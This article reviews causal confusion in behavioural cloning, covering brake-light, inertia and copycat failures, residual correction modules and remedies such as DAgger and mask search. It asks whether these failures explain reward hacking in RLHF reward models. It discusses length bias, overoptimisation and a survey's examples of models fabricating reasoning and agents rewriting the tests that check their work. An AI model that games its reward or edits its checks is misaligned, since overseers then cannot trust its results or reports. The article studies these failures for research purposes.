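# Causal confusion in imitation learning and invariant prediction as precedents for reward hacking

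## What do an imitating policy and an exploited reward model have in common?

Causal confusion occurs when a system that learns to act by copying recorded behaviour comes to rely on something that accompanied the expert's decisions without influencing them. The system then goes wrong once it has to act alone. In reward hacking, a system learns to act by maximising a score, and training raises the score while whatever the designers wanted the score to measure stagnates or gets worse. Causal confusion is mostly a problem in robotics and automated driving, while reward hacking has become a routine worry for people who train language models. Some researchers treat the two as related, and an example of each helps to explain why.

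The usual example of causal confusion comes from *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019), which describes a neural network that learns to drive from recordings of a human driver. Its input is an image of the road and the dashboard, including a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. Braking usually lasts longer than one video frame, so in the recordings the light is an excellent predictor that the driver will keep braking. The network reaches a low training error by braking when the light is on. On the road it drives badly, because the light comes on only after the car brakes and so can't prompt the network to start braking. An identical network trained with the dashboard masked out has to respond to pedestrians instead, and it drives well.

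The second example comes from language models. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) used WebGPT, a collection of 19,600 human comparisons between answers to open-ended questions. People preferred the longer answer in only 55.7% of the pairs, but a reward model (a model that learns from such comparisons to score answers) produced scores that correlated with length at 0.72 across answers to the same question. When the researchers trained a language model to earn high scores, its average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens (word fragments). They then sorted the answers by length into bands of 20 tokens and compared scores before and after training within each band. Only 2% of the gain remained, and the rest came from the shift to longer answers.

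In each example, a feature predicts well in recorded data but loses its value once a policy acts. The car example is clearer because its inventors could design it as an illustration. Length is a less clear case because a longer answer may also be more informative. Simulated judges (language models standing in for human raters) preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's 58% of the time. But they also preferred the answers of a model that Singhal and colleagues had rewarded only for length 56% of the time.

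### Copying actions and maximising scores

A policy is a rule that turns what a system observes into what it does. Behavioural cloning is the simplest way to obtain one from an expert. Someone records pairs of observations x and expert actions a, and supervised learning then finds the policy π that minimises the total error

Σ loss(π(x), a)

over those pairs. This is ordinary prediction, and the ordinary check is to measure the error on recordings held back from training. The check assumes that future inputs will resemble the recorded ones. A policy in use violates that assumption by itself, because its own actions help to determine what it observes next. The change in inputs is an instance of covariate shift, meaning that the distribution of inputs changes while the correct rule from input to action stays the same. The human driver would brake for a pedestrian whether or not the light was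 on, but the recordings contain few moments with a pedestrian close by and the light off.

Reward models serve tasks that are hard to demonstrate and whose goals are hard to write down, such as giving a helpful answer. People find it easier to say which of two answers they prefer. The standard way to turn such choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry formula, which two statisticians published in 1952. It assumes that each answer y to a prompt x has a hidden score r(x, y), and that

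P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp r(x, y₁) / (exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)).

The probability depends only on the difference between the scores. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible under the formula. The result is the learned reward. The true reward, which nobody observes directly, is the quantity the designers wanted the model to measure.

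The last step is reinforcement learning: a policy tries out answers, receives the learned reward for each, and shifts towards whatever scored well. In language models the whole sequence goes by the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers usually start from a reference policy, a model that already writes sensible text, and maximise

average r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ reference policy).

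The second term is the KL penalty. It grows as the policy's distribution of answers moves away from that of the reference policy, and β sets its weight. The best policy under this objective has a known form, which Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, take as their starting point. It gives each answer a probability proportional to

(probability under the reference policy) × exp(r(x, y) / β).

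This formula can strongly amplify a slight preference in the labels, even when the reward model describes those labels without error. Suppose that answers come in a long and a short version of equal quality, that the reference policy writes each half the time, and that labellers pick the long version in 55.7% of comparisons. The Bradley–Terry formula then gives the long version a lead of ln(0.557/0.443), or about 0.23 points. With β = 0.1, the optimised policy multiplies the odds of a long answer by exp(2.3), roughly ten, and so writes long answers about 91% of the time.

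A policy that raises the learned reward in this way without raising the true reward is hacking the learned reward, though exact definitions vary. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) requires that the score correlate with the true reward on the behaviour of some base policy, and that optimising the score leave the true reward lower than the base policy's. The correlation condition excludes cases such as training on the exact negative of the true reward, which would also do damage but which nobody would call hacking, because that score was never a sensible stand-in. The WebGPT example is doubtful under this definition, because the simulated judges slightly preferred the longer answers, but it fits the wider sense of the term, in which the true reward may merely stagnate. The true reward can also fall. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and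 Hilton, 2022), a large reward model stood in for the true reward, and policies were optimised against smaller models trained on its judgements. The true reward rose at first and later fell.

The pattern is an instance of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), the most common form of reward hacking inflates surface features such as length, politeness or agreement with the user. The survey also uses the term for many other behaviors, including fabricating reasoning and rewriting the tests meant to check an agent's work. One explanation may not fit all of these.

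Reward models can still be biased by length, though no longer always towards longer answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics, where a correct solution can be short or wordy. All five showed a bias related to length. An older model favoured wordy solutions, while several newer ones, whose developers had curated the data to counter that bias, penalised wordiness enough to prefer some short wrong answers to long correct ones. Correcting the policy's reward instead of the reward model's data can also have side effects. When Lamparth and colleagues subtracted a penalty for length during reinforcement learning, the answers became shorter as intended, but they also became more confident in tone and less often correct on open-ended factual questions. Neither side effect appeared without the penalty.

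### Observing a feature and setting it

Statistics about recorded data describe what goes together. To predict what happens when something acts, one also needs to know what influences what, and causal models supply a notation for it. A structural causal model has one equation for each variable,

variable := f(its direct causes, noise),

where the sign := marks a one-way assignment. Drawing an arrow from each cause to its effect gives the causal graph. An intervention, written do(X = x), deletes the equation for X and puts the constant x in its place. In the graph, the arrows into X disappear and everything else stays as it was.

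Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), in their survey *Causal Machine Learning*, use an espresso machine to illustrate the difference between observing a variable and setting it. Boiler pressure determines the gauge reading, so a high reading is good evidence of high pressure, but forcing the needle to zero doesn't change the pressure. If X is the reading and Y the pressure, P(Y given X) depends heavily on X, while P(Y given do(X)) equals P(Y).

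The gauge is an effect of the thing it predicts. Two variables can also go together because a third influences both, and such a common cause is a confounder. Gao and colleagues suggest an example that fits the case of long answers. Suppose that how informative an answer is affects both its length and its quality, and that length has no effect of its own:

length ← informativeness → quality

Let half of all answers be informative. Informative answers are long 80% of the time and good 90% of the time; the others are long 20% of the time and good 30% of the time. Among the long answers in a recorded sample, 80% are then informative, so the share of good ones is

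P(good given long) = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78.

For short answers the same sum gives 0.42. Length is therefore a useful predictor, and a reward model that could not measure informativeness well would be right to use it if prediction were its only job. Now make every answer long by padding it. Padding cuts the arrow from informativeness to length, half of the answers are still informative, and

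P(good given do(long)) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.60.

Cutting every answer short also gives 0.60. The entire difference between 0.78 and 0.42 came from the confounder.

The brake light example has the same causal structure. De Haan and colleagues treat what the driver saw and did at the previous moment as the confounder. It determines whether the light is on now and, through the current state of the road, also affects whether the driver brakes now. Switching the light on by hand would not make the driver brake.

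A feature is causal if it influences the target, and spurious if it predicts the target in the training data without influencing it. The distinction therefore depends on what the target is. In driving, the target is the expert's action, which the recordings contain, but a reward model has two candidate targets, the label that a person gave and the true reward behind it. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao et al., 2025) draws a causal graph with an arrow from length to the label, because raters may be swayed by length. Length is then a causal feature of the label but a spurious feature of the true reward, so even a model that correctly explained the labels would still rely on it.

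In practice it is also hard to tell which features are spurious. Lamparth and colleagues use a statistical test that classifies a feature as spurious if it adds no information about the expected true reward once the prompt and the other measured features are known. In the graph above, length is spurious by this test only if informativeness is among the measured features. If informativeness is not measured, length is classified as relevant, although its causal role has not changed.

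### The proposed link

The idea that acting on a correlation can destroy it is older than either literature. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, brought it into AI safety in causal terms. They distinguished selection, which picks out existing cases that score well on a measure, from intervention, which changes how the cases come about. For example, a teacher who alters grades raises the measure without improving learning. They used the name "causal Goodhart" only for failures that arise from intervention, and stressed that selection alone can also make a measure unreliable, for instance by favouring cases that scored well by chance or by reaching extreme cases where the old relationship no longer holds.

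Tien, He and colleagues (2022) made the connection with imitation learning explicit in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, a paper for ICLR 2023. They presented it as the first systematic study of causal confusion in learned rewards and ran experiments on simulated robots. Their graph of preference learning separates causal features, which influence the true reward, from nuisance features, which only correlate with the causal ones. These correspond to the road and the dashboard, respectively, in the driving example. They used the term "reward misidentification" for cases where a learned reward has low error on held-out comparisons but leads to poor true reward when a policy optimises it.

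Later work uses causal vocabulary mostly to design better reward models. *Beyond Reward Hacking* aims to learn a reward that would stay the same if a spurious factor such as length had been different. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) tries to separate causal from non-causal information inside the reward model, with length and flattery of the user as test cases. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) examines how the data is collected. The same user often writes the prompt and judges the answers, so the user's purpose can influence both the prompt and the judgment. For example, a doctor may ask specialised questions and also prefer answers full of technical detail. The doctor's expertise is then a confounder that can't be detected by inspecting the answers.

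These papers establish that the language of causal confusion can describe reward models, but whether reward hacking is the same failure remains uncertain for two reasons. First, the cloned driver reaches unfamiliar situations through its own mistakes, whereas reinforcement learning searches for answers that score well and will find a flaw in the learned reward if exploiting it raises the score. Second, it is unclear whether this search amounts to an intervention on length. A policy that pads its answers changes length without changing informativeness, but a policy that adds relevant facts increases informativeness, the common cause of length and quality, so both rise.

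The choice of remedy depends on the answer. If reward models fail because they rely on correlates rather than causes, methods that distinguish the two should make the models harder to exploit. If they fail because the training comparisons never covered the answers an optimised policy writes, new comparisons on those answers may help more than any causal method. If strong enough optimisation can exploit any imperfect reward model, remedies borrowed from imitation learning can at best delay the failure.

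## Why can a cloned policy do worse when it is given more information?

The network in the brake light example drives better with the dashboard hidden. This is surprising because the full image contains everything in the masked one, and a network can in principle learn to ignore the rest. In ordinary prediction, extra inputs do harm mainly when data are scarce, and the harm is visible as higher error on held-out data. With a cloned policy, an extra input can lower the held-out error and still make the policy worse at its task. De Haan and colleagues consider worse performance with more information the telltale symptom of causal confusion.

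### How the last action becomes a shortcut

The brake light is only the most obvious sign of a past action in a policy's observations. While a car brakes, the speedometer reading also falls and the scenery changes less and less from one video frame to the next. A network can infer what the driver just did from any of these signs. Because experts mostly continue what they are doing, such a sign predicts the next action very well, and it may be easier to detect than a distant traffic light.

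In the recordings, the trace of the last action always comes from an expert who had a reason for it. Once the policy acts by itself, the trace comes from its own last action, which may have been a mistake. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, describe a car that brakes when it should not. The next observation shows a braking car, so the policy keeps braking. They attribute this to covariate shift and reject the causal explanation, but the sequence of events is the same under either account.

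Held-out error misses the problem because the expert rarely changes action. Suppose an expert either brakes or accelerates at every step and switches between them on 2 steps in 100. A policy that always repeats the previous action is then 98% accurate on the training recordings and on held-out recordings like them. But when the policy drives, it repeats its own previous action, so it never starts to brake if the car is moving at the outset and never moves off if the car is standing still. A policy that responded to the road but made a random mistake on 5% of steps would be less accurate on the recordings but would drive far better.

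Real networks probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose that when the road calls for a change, a policy makes the change with probability q and otherwise repeats its last action. On recordings it gets one chance per change, because the next observation already contains the trace of the expert's new action, and repeating is then correct again. Its error rate is

0.02 × (1 − q).

On the road, nothing puts the trace right. The policy repeats the old action until it happens to change, which takes (1 − q)/q extra steps on average. As long as these delays are short compared with the time between changes, the share of wrong steps is about

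0.02 × (1 − q)/q.

For q = 0.5, the error is 1% on recordings and 2% on the road. For q = 0.1, it is 1.8% on recordings and 18% on the road. Two policies whose held-out error differs by less than one percentage point can therefore differ ninefold in their error on the road. Training does little to raise q because the road and the last action conflict in only 2 of every 100 recorded steps. The recordings thus have poor coverage of these conflicts, which the policy will meet constantly once it makes a mistake.

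### Benchmarks with the previous action added

De Haan and colleagues looked for this effect in five standard control tasks: MountainCar, in which a weak car has to rock its way out of a valley; Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot; and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. For each task, they trained an expert by reinforcement learning, recorded its behaviour, and cloned it with two networks that had the same architecture. One network received the usual observation. The other also received the expert's previous action, as an extra number in MountainCar and Hopper and as a small symbol drawn on the screen in the Atari games. In MountainCar and Hopper, the first network received random noise in place of the extra number, so the two inputs were the same size.

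Both kinds of network reached almost zero error on held-out recordings. When they had to act, the networks given the usual observation earned rewards that approached the expert's as the number of demonstrations grew. Those also given the previous action either needed many more demonstrations to do as well or failed completely. In Pong, the network given the previous action had the lower validation loss but earned the lower reward, so choosing by validation loss would have selected the worse policy.

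A learner can't avoid causal confusion simply by keeping the inputs that predict best. De Haan and colleagues estimated how much information each input in MountainCar carries about the expert's action. The two inputs that influence the expert carried 0.377 and 0.707 bits. The previous action, which doesn't influence the expert, carried 0.654 bits, more than one of the actual causes.

These tests are artificial because the researchers added a clean copy of the previous action to the input, which makes the shortcut about as easy to find as it could be. The tests show that a trace of the previous action can ruin a policy, but not how often such traces occur in ordinary sensor data.

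### Steering, inertia and copycats

Driving offers more natural examples, the oldest of which predates the term causal confusion by more than a decade. In *Off-Road Obstacle Avoidance through End-to-End Learning*, Muller, Ben and colleagues (2005) trained a network to steer a 50-centimetre truck around obstacles using images from two cameras. They gave it one pair of images at a time, although a sequence would have made nearby obstacles easier to detect. They explained that steering changes slowly, so the current rate of turn is an excellent predictor of the next steering angle, and successive images reveal that rate. They argued that a network given several images would keep turning at the same rate, and the robot "would simply turn in circles". They reported no experiment to support this argument for their design choice.

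Their results also show that held-out error can mislead in the opposite way, by being high for a policy that drives well. The single-image network chose a different direction (left, straight or right) from the human driver on 35.8% of test frames, but they report that it still avoided obstacles very well. Often the two differed because either side of an obstacle was a reasonable way round, or because the network started its turn a little earlier or later than the human.

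*Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Devin and colleagues, 2019) compares policies with and without a history of the car's recent path. The expert was the built-in navigation system of the video game Grand Theft Auto V, which supplied 2.5 million frames. The network received a view of the road ahead and an overhead plan of nearby vehicles and pedestrians. In one version the plan also showed the path the car had just taken, and in another it showed a rough road map. The table gives the results with the plan oriented in the direction of travel. The held-out loss, which the paper calls perplexity, measures how poorly a network predicts the expert's actions, so lower is better.

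| Added to the plan | Held-out loss | Average distance between interventions | Collisions per 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.989 | 268.95 | 3.38 |
| Recent path of the car | 0.834 | 144.92 | 6.49 |
| Road map | 1.010 | 218.94 | 4.12 |

The history made the network better at predicting the expert and much worse at driving. The road map also added information and shortened the distance, but it slightly raised the held-out loss. An ordinary validation check would have counted against the map and in favour of the history.

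The individual figures are rough because the number of collisions varied a lot between runs. But the pattern recurred when the plan always had north at the top. Adding the history lowered the loss from 0.969 to 0.853 but also cut the distance from 235.85 to 96.70. The pattern appeared even though the researchers had disturbed the expert's driving at intervals so that the recordings would include recoveries from errors. Wang and colleagues attributed the result to overfitting to the expert's data. De Haan and colleagues reprinted the comparison without the map as evidence that causal confusion occurs in realistic driving.

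A policy can make this mistake even without a history of past observations. In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019), the network received a single image, a navigation command and the car's current speed. In recorded driving, a stationary car is almost always still stationary a moment later, so the network learned to associate low speed with not accelerating. In a driving simulator, it stopped too often and had difficulty starting again, which Codevilla and colleagues named the inertia problem. They couldn't simply remove the speed input, because the network needs it to tell whether to accelerate or brake to reach its target speed.

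They counted a test drive as an inertia failure if the car stood still, with no throttle, for at least the last 8 seconds before time ran out. The share of these failures rose with the amount of training data. They trained networks on 10, 50 and 100 hours of recordings, and most of their best results overall came from 10 hours. Their explanation is that a few simple behaviours dominate everyday driving, so the variety in the data grows more slowly than the volume. In the arithmetic above, the expert would still change action on 2 steps in 100 after extra hours of similar traffic, so repeating the previous action would still be 98% accurate.

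Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) called the general pattern the copycat problem in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*. They expected it wherever an expert's actions are strongly correlated over time and past actions are easy to recover from the observations. To test this, they cloned experts on six simulated robots. The clones saw the joint positions at the last two steps but not the velocities. They then trained a separate small network to predict a policy's next action from its previous nine actions alone.

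On all six robots, the clone's actions were easier to predict than the expert's. For Hopper, the prediction error for the clone was about an eighth of that for the expert. The more predictable a clone's actions were compared with its expert's, the smaller the share of the expert's reward it tended to earn. Some clones of HalfCheetah, a running robot, never started moving.

Even so, history helped on five of the six robots, where a policy that saw two steps of joint positions did better than one that saw only the current positions. For HalfCheetah, the average reward was −38 with one step and 820 with two, compared with 1,336 for the expert. Two successive positions reveal the robot's velocity, which it needs in order to run, as well as its last action. More information therefore lowers performance only if the trace of the last action does more harm than the rest of the added information does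 good. In the MountainCar and Hopper tests of de Haan and colleagues, the ordinary observation already described the robot's state, so adding the last action provided little besides the shortcut.

### Robots in 2025 and 2026

Robot imitation policies still rarely use past observations. According to *BPP* (2026), a paper on policies with long memories, adding them often lowers performance, and copying the last action is only one cause. A network can also learn other irrelevant patterns across a long sequence of observations.

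A single image can also contain a trace of the past. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) examines large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. One test involved packing a fast food order. Every training episode began with two burgers on the table, and the operator always packed one first, so a single remaining burger became a signal to go on to the next item. In altered versions of the task, the models skipped the burger they should have packed first and reached for the fries. The burger count worked like the brake light, because in the recordings it reflected what the operator had just done.

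These models also learn shortcuts that don't involve past actions. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) describes models that infer the task from features of the scene instead of from the instruction. If the scene suggests one task and the instruction names another, such a model carries out the task the scene suggests. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) describes the reverse failure, in which the instruction steers the arm directly and overrides what the camera shows about the object's position. Both failures can occur because demonstrations tend to pair the same scene with the same instruction and the same movement, so either the scene or the instruction is enough to predict the action.

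Objects in the background can mislead a policy in the same way, as Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues (2025) show with a linear model in *CIVIL*. Suppose that a robot learns to reach for a cup and that a bowl always stands beside it. Let c be how far the cup has moved from its usual place and b how far the bowl has moved. In every demonstration b = c, and the expert's hand moves by c. A policy that moves the hand by

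w × c + (1 − w) × b

then makes no error on the demonstrations, whatever the value of w. If someone later moves the bowl by 20 cm and leaves the cup alone, the hand misses the cup by (1 − w) × 20 cm, or 10 cm when w is one half. A thousand more demonstrations with the bowl beside the cup would say nothing about w, but a few with the bowl elsewhere would determine it.

Dai and colleagues also had ten people teach a robot arm to place a cup under a coffee machine. Plain cloning succeeded in about 40% of tests. When people also marked and named the relevant objects, the success rate exceeded 77%, even though the resulting policy learned from slightly fewer demonstrations. Causal confusion probably explains only part of the gap, because the markers also gave the robot the objects' positions, and the clutter on the table was already randomly placed during the demonstrations.

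### A shortcut that more data cannot remove

More varied recordings would break the link between bowl and cup, but *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (Guo, Dong and colleagues, November 2026) describes a link that no recording can break. The method starts from a large pretrained robot policy whose weights stay fixed. A human operator watches the robot and takes over when it goes wrong. A small second network, the correction module, learns from these takeovers to correct the policy. At each step the policy proposes an action b, the module adds Δ, and the robot carries out b + Δ. If the operator chose h instead of b, the obvious training label for the module is h − b.

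It seems sensible to show the module what the large policy proposed, since the right correction depends on what needs correcting. Guo and colleagues prove that this input makes the module's task identical to plain cloning. The module's error on a training example is

Δ − (h − b) = (b + Δ) − h.

The right-hand side is the error of a policy f = b + Δ that tries to copy the operator's action directly. Because b is among the inputs, there is a one-to-one correspondence between modules and such policies, given by Δ = f − b. Each module has the same error as its corresponding policy, so the best module gives the best policy and vice versa. This holds for any training set and any way of scoring the errors, provided the module can represent any function of its inputs.

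Suppose the operator moves the gripper to position 10 twice. The large policy had proposed 12 the first time and 7 the second, so the labels are −2 and +3. A module that receives the proposal b as input can fit both labels by computing 10 − b. Its output then cancels the proposal, and the robot goes to 10 whatever the proposal was. The module still has to work out the 10 from the camera images, so it has to do the whole task in the situations where a much larger network has already failed.

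More data doesn't help because the label contains −b by definition, so the module can always reproduce that part by copying b from its input and reversing the sign. In driving, the last action predicts the next one on 98% of steps, but recordings with more starts and stops would weaken that link. Extra takeovers can make the module a better clone of the operator, but the task is still cloning. Unlike the brake light, which had no influence on the driver's action, b is a cause of the label, because the researchers subtract it. It does not influence the operator's choice.

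The theorem alone does not prove that the robot will perform worse. A cloned policy that receives b could learn to follow it wherever it is good, and a module that ignores b is also among the candidates. How much performance suffers depends on which solution a small network learns from only a few takeovers. Guo and colleagues' evidence on this comes from an experiment in which a simulated robot places a soft pad on a target. The large policy succeeded in 57.5% of attempts by itself and in 40.0% with a module that saw its proposed action. It succeeded in 95.0% with a module that saw only the size of the proposed movement.

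In many of the failed attempts with the confused module, the gripper hovered over the target and moved slightly back and forth until time ran out. The average overlap between pad and target still rose from 39.3% to 50.9% with this module, but it reached 80.4% with the better one. Each figure is an average over ten trials of one simulated task.

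## Is causal confusion a causal error or a shortage of data, and what cures it?

Researchers agree on how a cloned policy goes wrong when it relies on its own last action, but they disagree about why. De Haan and colleagues hold that the policy has learned the wrong causal graph, while Spencer and colleagues hold that it was trained on too few examples of the situations its actions later lead to. The remedy depends partly on who is right. If the graph is wrong, researchers need a way to identify which inputs the expert uses, whereas a shortage of data calls for examples from the right situations or a different weighting of the existing ones.

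### The case for a wrong causal graph

The argument of de Haan and colleagues starts from the confounder, the previous state and action, which makes even inputs that the expert ignores correlate with the expert's next action. Once the imitator acts, the inputs come about in a different way, and de Haan and colleagues treat any such change as an intervention on the inputs. To cope with every possible change, a policy has to predict

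P(expert's action given do(inputs)).

They then prove that only a model with the right graph can get all these predictions right. Setting the inputs by hand cuts the arrows into them, so the previous moment can no longer link an ignored input to the action. An input is then related to the action only if an arrow runs from that input to the action. Two models that agree on every such prediction therefore agree on which inputs matter. The proof assumes faithfulness, which means every arrow in the graph produces a statistical dependence.

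Their last premise is that recordings alone can't reveal the graph. A standard test from causal discovery keeps an input if it adds information about the expert's action beyond what the previous state and action provide. In MountainCar, the two inputs that the expert used added only 0.013 and 0.019 bits, less than the 0.027 bits that the irrelevant input added. The test fails because the previous state and action determine the car's current position and speed exactly, so those two inputs add almost nothing. The recordings therefore violate faithfulness, and de Haan and colleagues conclude that the learner has to intervene.

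### The case for a shortage of data

Spencer and colleagues reject the claim that these tests involve confounding at all. By the standard definition, an input s and an action a are confounded if P(a given s) differs from P(a given do(s)). In the tests of de Haan and colleagues, the policy receives everything the expert used. Once those inputs are known, the previous moment tells nothing more about the expert's choice. For the driver,

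P(brake given pedestrian, light) = P(brake given pedestrian, do(light)).

The two sides would differ if the network's input were only the light, but the input also includes the road. Ordinary prediction therefore already gives the causal answer if it is done well enough.

"Well enough" involves three conditions: unlimited data, a policy class rich enough to contain the expert's rule, and full support, meaning every combination of inputs has some chance of appearing in the recordings. The rules "brake for pedestrians" and "brake when the light is on" differ only when there is a pedestrian and no light, or a light and no pedestrian. If such moments make up 2 steps in 100, a learner with enough data and capacity can tell the rules apart. If they never occur, both rules fit perfectly and more recordings of the same kind won't help. A network that is too small or poorly trained will make some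 errors in either case. Spencer and colleagues argue that these errors are unevenly distributed, because the network relies on features that predict well in the recordings but shift once it acts.

They also cloned experts on common control tasks, with 25 demonstrations per task and thorough training. In MountainCar, the expert scored −99.6, a clone without the previous action as an input scored −107.8, and a clone with it scored −105.4. On Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, adding the previous action lowered the average score from 5,349 to 4,451, but the scores varied too much for the drop to be conclusive. These results suggest that better training can remove most of the problem in simple tasks, but they don't cover the Atari games, where the shortcut also did damage.

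The two arguments are compatible. De Haan and colleagues prove that a policy that can handle every intervention has the right causal graph, and Spencer and colleagues argue that cloning with full support produces such a policy. Spencer and colleagues have the better case on whether the tests contain confounding, because the learner could see all of the expert's reasons. But "more data" is incomplete advice, because more hours of ordinary traffic may add hardly any of the missing combinations. The causal graph shows which combinations are missing and which input a designer could remove instead of collecting them.

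Both sides accept that cloning fails even with infinite data if a confounder is hidden from the learner. Whether it is hidden can depend on the sensors. If the camera is too coarse to show a pedestrian, the pedestrian becomes a hidden common cause of the brake light and the driver's next action, and no amount of footage will fix the policy.

### How small errors add up

The covariate shift account includes bounds on how much loss a small error rate can cause. Suppose a task lasts T steps, each with a loss between 0 and 1, and a clone departs from the expert's choice in a fraction ε of the situations the expert meets. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) show in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that, with plain cloning, the clone's total loss exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε.

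If a run has T = 100 steps and the clone errs at a rate of ε = 0.001 per step in the expert's situations, it makes 0.1 mistakes per run on average. In the worst case, these mistakes all come at the first step, and each leads to unfamiliar situations where every later step also goes wrong. The clone then gets an average of 0.1 × 100 = 10 steps wrong per run.

The worst case is not far-fetched. Ross and colleagues cite an example in which a program learns to predict the next item of a sequence from the correct previous item, but in use receives its own previous prediction. The expected number of mistakes is

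T/2 + 1/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1)) / (4ε),

which comes to 4.7 for the same T and ε. With two possible items, the formula describes a predictor that carries each error forward until another error happens to reverse it.

A much lower limit applies if ε is the error rate in the situations the learner itself reaches. Let u be the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over right after it. In the proof, the expert at first chooses every action, and the learner then replaces the expert one step at a time. Each replacement adds at most u, and only when the learner's action differs from the expert's. The T replacements therefore add at most uTε, or 0.1 in the example if u = 1.

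Spencer and colleagues add an intermediate case, in which the learner visits no situation more than C times as often as the expert did. Its error rate in the situations it visits is then at most Cε. Replacing ε with Cε gives a bound of TCuε.

| Limit on extra cost | Situations in which ε is the error rate | Value for T = 100, ε = 0.001, u = 1, C = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| T²ε | The expert's | 10 |
| TCuε | The expert's, with C finite | 0.5 |
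| uTε | The learner's own | 0.1 |

These are upper limits rather than forecasts. An error rate of 0.001 is harder to reach in the situations the learner encounters than in those the expert encounters.

The ratio C also explains the earlier arithmetic about a policy that responds to a change in the road with probability q at each step. A conflict between the road and the last action lasts one step in the recordings but 1/q steps on average when the policy drives, so C is about 1/q. For q = 0.1, C is about 10, which matches the tenfold rise in error on the road. If the expert never meets such a conflict, C is infinite and only the limit T²ε still applies.

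The value of u is small in tasks where the expert can correct a mistake within a few steps, but it can be as large as T if one wrong action sends the car over a cliff. In that case, uTε is no better than T²ε.

### Asking the expert again

Ross and colleagues designed DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, to lower the error rate in the situations the learner itself reaches. It begins with ordinary cloning. The resulting policy acts, and the expert gives the right action for each situation it reached. DAgger adds these pairs to the dataset, trains a new policy on all the data, and repeats the cycle. In early rounds, the expert can also take some of the steps, so that a poor policy doesn't spend those rounds in situations a better one would never reach.

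When the learner's car brakes for no reason, DAgger adds a useful example in which the car is braking, the road is clear, and the expert's label is to accelerate. On the covariate shift account, this example supplies a combination that was missing from the training data. On the causal account, it comes close to an experiment, because the learner's mistake set the previous action without the expert's usual reasons. DAgger should work on either account, so its success can't settle the dispute.

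In one test, a program had to steer a racing-game kart along a track floating in space. More laps by the human expert didn't improve plain cloning, because the laps were very similar and contained no recoveries. After 15 rounds of DAgger, each adding one lap of about 1,000 examples, the policy no longer fell off the track.

In Super Mario Bros., the policy's input included its last six actions, so the shortcut was available. A policy trained only on the expert's recordings often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped from further away, so the recordings never showed how to get free. DAgger's policies learned to get free after getting stuck in earlier rounds, even though their input still included the past actions.

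Using a model's past outputs as inputs does little harm when the rest of the input remains reliable. In a handwriting task, a classifier that read each letter separately got 82% of them right. When the previous letter was added as an input, accuracy rose to 83.6% with plain training and 85.5% with DAgger. A wrong guess changed only a small part of the next input and did not affect the image of the next letter.

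DAgger's main drawback is the amount of expert time it requires. The Mario expert was a planning program that could answer any number of queries. A human expert has to keep naming the right action while the learner's mistakes determine what happens, which Spencer and colleagues consider impractical in many settings. With a real car, this may also endanger the driver. DAgger's guarantee also requires the number of rounds to grow roughly in proportion to T, and some available policy to do well across all the collected situations.

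### Searching for the right inputs

De Haan and colleagues tried to use fewer queries by searching for the right graph directly. The expert either uses or ignores each of the n inputs, so there are 2ⁿ possible graphs. They trained one network to cover all of them. For each training example, they drew a random mask that set some inputs to zero, and gave the network both the masked inputs and the mask. The trained network thus contains a policy for every mask, and the remaining step is to find the best mask.

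One way to search the masks is to pick one, run its policy for an episode, and record the total reward. A linear regression then estimates how much each input adds to the reward, and later episodes favour masks with the inputs that seem to help. For 30 inputs there are about a billion masks, but the regression has to estimate only 30 weights and a constant, because it assumes that each input contributes separately.

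The other way is to query the expert. The procedure runs a mixture of the policies to collect situations, picks those in which the policies' actions differ most from mask to mask, and asks the expert what to do there. It then prefers the masks whose policies match the expert's answers.

On MountainCar and Hopper, the search with rewards found the correct set of inputs within tens of episodes and performed nearly as well as a clone trained without the previous action. De Haan and colleagues also ran GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning), which trains a policy until a second network can't distinguish its behaviour from the expert's. GAIL needed about 1,500 episodes to do as well on Hopper. Its learning curves were similar with and without the previous action, so causal confusion did not seem to affect it. DAgger needed hundreds of expert queries on MountainCar and tens of thousands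 on Hopper to reach similar rewards, far more than the search with queries.

Training with random masks was not enough by itself. A network trained this way and given all the inputs at test time did better than a plain behavioral clone on MountainCar and Hopper, but clearly worse than one using the selected mask.

The Atari games were harder because their input is an image, where masking single pixels is pointless. De Haan and colleagues first trained another network to compress each image into 30 or 50 numbers, hoping each number would describe one aspect of the scene. The search with rewards then improved performance on all three games. On Pong and UpNDown, it matched a clone that used the same compression but had never seen the previous action. Expert queries did not help on Atari, and de Haan and colleagues suspect that agreement with the expert is an imperfect guide to reward.

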